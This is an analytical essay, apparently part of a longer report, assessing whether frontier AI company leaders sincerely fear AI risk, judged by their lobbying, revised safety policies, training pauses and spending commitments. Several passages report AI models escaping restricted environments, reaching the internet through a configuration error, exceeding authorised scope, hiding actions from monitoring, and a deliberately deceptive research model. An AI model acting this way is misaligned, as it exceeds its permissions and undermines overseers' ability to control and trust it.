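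Anthropic's record is more consistent, but critics who share its fears think the company gets too much credit. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that Anthropic lobbied against mandatory safety policies and that its representatives tell governments little more about extinction than OpenAI's lobbyists do. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports other critics' accusations that Anthropic opposed independent agencies and whistleblower protections, and that Clark falsely claimed New York's RAISE Act would harm small companies. These are accusations, and the most serious one, about what Anthropic's representatives tell governments, is hard to check because the meetings were private and have no public transcript.

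In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked California to remove most enforcement that could happen before any harm occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should judge companies by results. This argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents but much weaker for extinction, because a fine would be of little use afterwards. That makes the request odd for a company that fears an irreversible catastrophe.

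The bill SB 813 could have been a good test of the opposite kind. It would have let private organisations certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a legal defence if sued. A company that raised alarm only to get favourable regulation should have strongly supported it. The bill stalled in 2025, and the five companies said much less about it in public than about SB 1047, so it provides little evidence about any of them.

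Meta opposed most of these rules and has never based its public image on fear of AI. It would count as sincere if sincerity only required lobbying in line with one's public statements.

### Promises that the companies changed

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. It also promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that ASL-4 still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy and that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. Anthropic had left the dropped promise out of the main list of changes on its website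 but mentioned it in a linked document.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped a central promise of its policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month.

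Kaplan's argument may be right, but competition was easy to foresee in 2023. A promise to stop is valuable mainly because it still applies when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew its promise at that point, which made all its remaining voluntary promises less believable. The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check, since Anthropic judges how far ahead it is.

The other companies have similar records:

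- OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power in 2023 to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.
- Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.
- xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety policy and published one that August.
- Meta published a policy in February 2025 under which it would stop developing a model whose risks were critical and could not be reduced. Nobody outside the company knows whether a model has come close.

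Anthropic kept one commitment at considerable cost when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, Nolan reports, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September.

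So Anthropic will give up money and powerful allies for some principles. This principle was about how a government may use AI, which is a separate issue from whether AI might escape human control.

### Pauses and cancelled releases

In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. The paused part prepares a model for release by rewarding it for good results, a method called reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking skill that the company's safety policy calls "Critical". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

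OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

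OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore got credit for pausing about three weeks longer than it did, though this does not make the pause a stunt.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to the report. Anthropic announced in August that it was halting outside tests of its models' hacking skills and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

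David Sacks offered a rival explanation for this kind of caution in a post on 13 September, quoted by Townhall (2026). He argued that AI companies face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He called trading some power for reliability "simply good business". Nvidia's behaviour supports him. Jensen Huang called extinction by AI "complete nonsense" in July, yet in September Nvidia began selling a system to stop agents from going rogue (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*).

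| Act | Cost | What it suggests about belief | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Criticism and lost trust | It will not stop alone, whatever it fears | A $30 billion fundraising |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training | It takes loss of control seriously in the short term | Liability after an attack on another company |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August 2026 | Several weeks of some training | The same | Liability, because its models had breached three organisations |
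| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training its best models | The same | A security flaw it had to repair anyway |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new flagship | It will give up revenue over a loss of control | Product quality, because customers want agents that obey |
| Anthropic and OpenAI accept embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Possible leaks and damaging reports | They are willing to let outsiders contradict them | Publicity, and in Anthropic's case a coming share sale |

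Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost the most, but it is also the easiest decision to explain without any fear of catastrophe. An agent that exceeds its authority is both dangerous and a bad product, so a company would hold it back whether or not its leaders feared catastrophe. In September 2026, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, but said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. If executives who aren't afraid of extinction also delay risky models, a delay is weak evidence of that fear.

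*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a stricter standard, a "governed pause", which stops work on the next model, begins before release, and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. OpenAI's August pause meets the first two conditions and partly meets the third, because Astra's hacking skills were approaching a threshold in an existing policy. The September pause was a response to an accident. Anthropic's suspension of its two most powerful models in June is not evidence of the company's beliefs, because the government ordered it.

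Embedded evaluators may eventually provide the best test of whether AI company leaders' stated concerns are sincere, because they can publish findings that a company seeking only good publicity would not want. METR and Redwood Research have already published a pilot review in which they found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

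Sacks doubts that METR is independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Damaging findings about Anthropic would be stronger evidence of METR's independence than findings about its main competitor. Anthropic also did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

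### "If you can't control it, then don't do it"

When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and Altman agreed, Sacks replied in a post that they should "go ahead", since Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and don't need permission to slow down. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". He then told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI would end humanity, and that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside", Asianet Newsable reports.

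He is right that no law prevents either company from slowing down alone. Anthropic also could not claim that its shareholders prevent it from doing so. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against its shareholders' financial interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Few chief executives of listed companies have as much freedom to make unprofitable decisions.

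The argument that leaders who feared AI would stop building it assumes that stopping would make the world safer. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if his company stays in the race, and a 21% chance if it leaves and less careful competitors take its place. He should then stay, even though he is terrified. If he thought leaving would lower the chance to 19%, he should leave. The decision depends on whether leaving would raise or lower the risk, not on how large the risk is, so a person can fear AI and build it without being a hypocrite.

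Nobody can measure a difference of one percentage point, and an executive who stands to become very rich has a strong incentive to think it favours him. Altman used this reasoning about Google in 2015. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to build a safer competitor, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 for similar stated reasons. Each founder hoped to make the race safer but also added another company to it.

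Anthropic also takes part so that it can do safety research on advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes how Anthropic researchers built a version of Claude in 2023 that secretly pursued its own goal, to test whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Such research is hard to do on a model too weak to deceive anyone. This justifies access to advanced models, but not necessarily selling them or building the most powerful one.

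Sacks calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly. Townhall's columnist agrees with his conclusion but describes AI as one of the most competitive sectors in America. That description undermines the conclusion, because a company that stops in a crowded market is quickly replaced. The figures suggest something in between. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the leading ones. If their developers kept up their pace, they would catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI about four months into a joint pause. But they might slow down too, because some of them learn from the leaders' models.

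The leaders would therefore lose little of their advantage by pausing for a few weeks, as OpenAI has done twice. Pausing for several years would do little good unless others also paused.

**China.** Sacks treats the two companies' failure to stop as proof of bad faith, even though he has himself given a reason why a sincere person might not stop. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he told CBS News, referring to China. He could answer that he opposes only a compulsory or complete pause and would let the two companies slow down if they wished, but their leaders could still sincerely fear that China would race ahead.

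Amodei proposes to deal with China by restricting its supply of chips. At Davos in January 2026, he said that without chip sales to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was confident the two of them could work something out. The restrictions would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but his statement is at least a conditional promise that people could hold him to.

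A company that slows down alone breaks no competition law, but an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce may do so, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept this as a justification.

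Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that antitrust law was an obstacle, then wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But antitrust law restricts agreements of this kind, and Sacks himself calls the two companies a duopoly. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge such a plan, so the government could remove much of the obstacle without suspending the law.

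### How a sincere racer would behave

An AI company leader may sincerely believe AI is dangerous but keep building it because he thinks others would do so less safely, or he may use that argument as an excuse. Both kinds of leader build powerful models, warn about them and complain about competitors, so those acts don't show whether a leader is sincere.

Financial commitments might show whether AI company leaders who are racing to build AI sincerely hope for a coordinated slowdown, because those who do would try to keep one affordable. But Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to spending at least $417 billion on chips and servers, which it must pay whatever happens to its business. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) puts the total at $475 billion, most of it impossible to cancel.

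One of these agreements shows how expensive stopping has become. Anthropic will pay Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the equipment is running, which Anthropic expected by December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If the machines stood idle for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic would waste about $1.1 billion. The contract costs about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026.

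Anthropic could use the machines to serve existing customers during a pause in training, but those customers want new models. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. In the language of costly signals, Anthropic has tied its hands by committing itself to the race. A leader who sincerely believes he can't influence the industry from behind might sign the same contracts, so they don't prove cynicism. But they do make him less likely to slow down when the time comes.

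A better test of leaders who say they would slow down if others did is how they act once others are willing. A sincere leader should publish the terms on which he would slow down, accept a fair offer from a competitor, and support a way of checking that everyone complies. An insincere one would add conditions whenever the old ones were about to be met. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept evaluators but will not limit its own pace unless the whole industry does. That position is consistent with sincerity only if Anthropic would accept an industry-wide limit strict enough to hurt it.

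Altman's agreement with Amodei in September was a first chance to test this. The two companies matched each other on evaluators, the least demanding of Amodei's three steps. They have not published a shared limit on training or on automating research. What a company leader does when far ahead would also be revealing, because he would have time to work on safety and could not blame a competitor if he didn't.

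### Judging the leaders separately

**Dario Amodei** very probably believes that AI is dangerous. He was working on the problem in 2016, and employees who know the company well say publicly that they share his fear. When critics accused Anthropic of "safety theater" in 2025, he replied that some of the company's claims could be verified now and others would depend on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

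Amodei's belief that Anthropic must keep building is more doubtful, because it suits him so well. In a message to staff published by WIRED in July 2025, he admitted that seeking investment from Gulf states would probably enrich dictators, but defended it because it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. Wilcox (2026), a hostile columnist, calls it hypocrisy to warn of doom while weakening safety promises on the way to a $1.5 trillion listing. The criticism of the broken promises is fair, but it doesn't show that Amodei disbelieves the warnings.

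**Sam Altman** has expressed the same fear since 2015, and no private message has contradicted it. But his position on licensing changed with the circumstances, and people who worked closely with him distrusted his explanations. OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release are better evidence than anything he says. They suggest a real fear of losing control of agents in the near future, but are much weaker evidence that he fears extinction.

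There is too little evidence to judge firmly whether **Demis Hassabis** and Google DeepMind are sincere. Legg's early estimate and Hassabis's signature in 2023 suggest that they are. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly insisted that the military would not use their technology, but Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 announcement that ended Google's pledge on weapons.

**Elon Musk** was probably sincere about the danger of AI but much less so about the remedy. He warned about AI for years when he had no AI company, and he supported SB 1047 even though it would have regulated him. But in March 2023 he signed the call for a six-month pause less than two weeks after his new AI company, X.AI, was incorporated in Nevada. He now has another financial interest in the AI race because Anthropic pays him for computing power.

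**Mark Zuckerberg** is hard to accuse of fear-mongering because he has mostly told people not to worry. He has a financial incentive to reassure the public, just as his rivals have one to impress it. Less of his private correspondence about extinction has become public than of OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether he is equally unworried in private.
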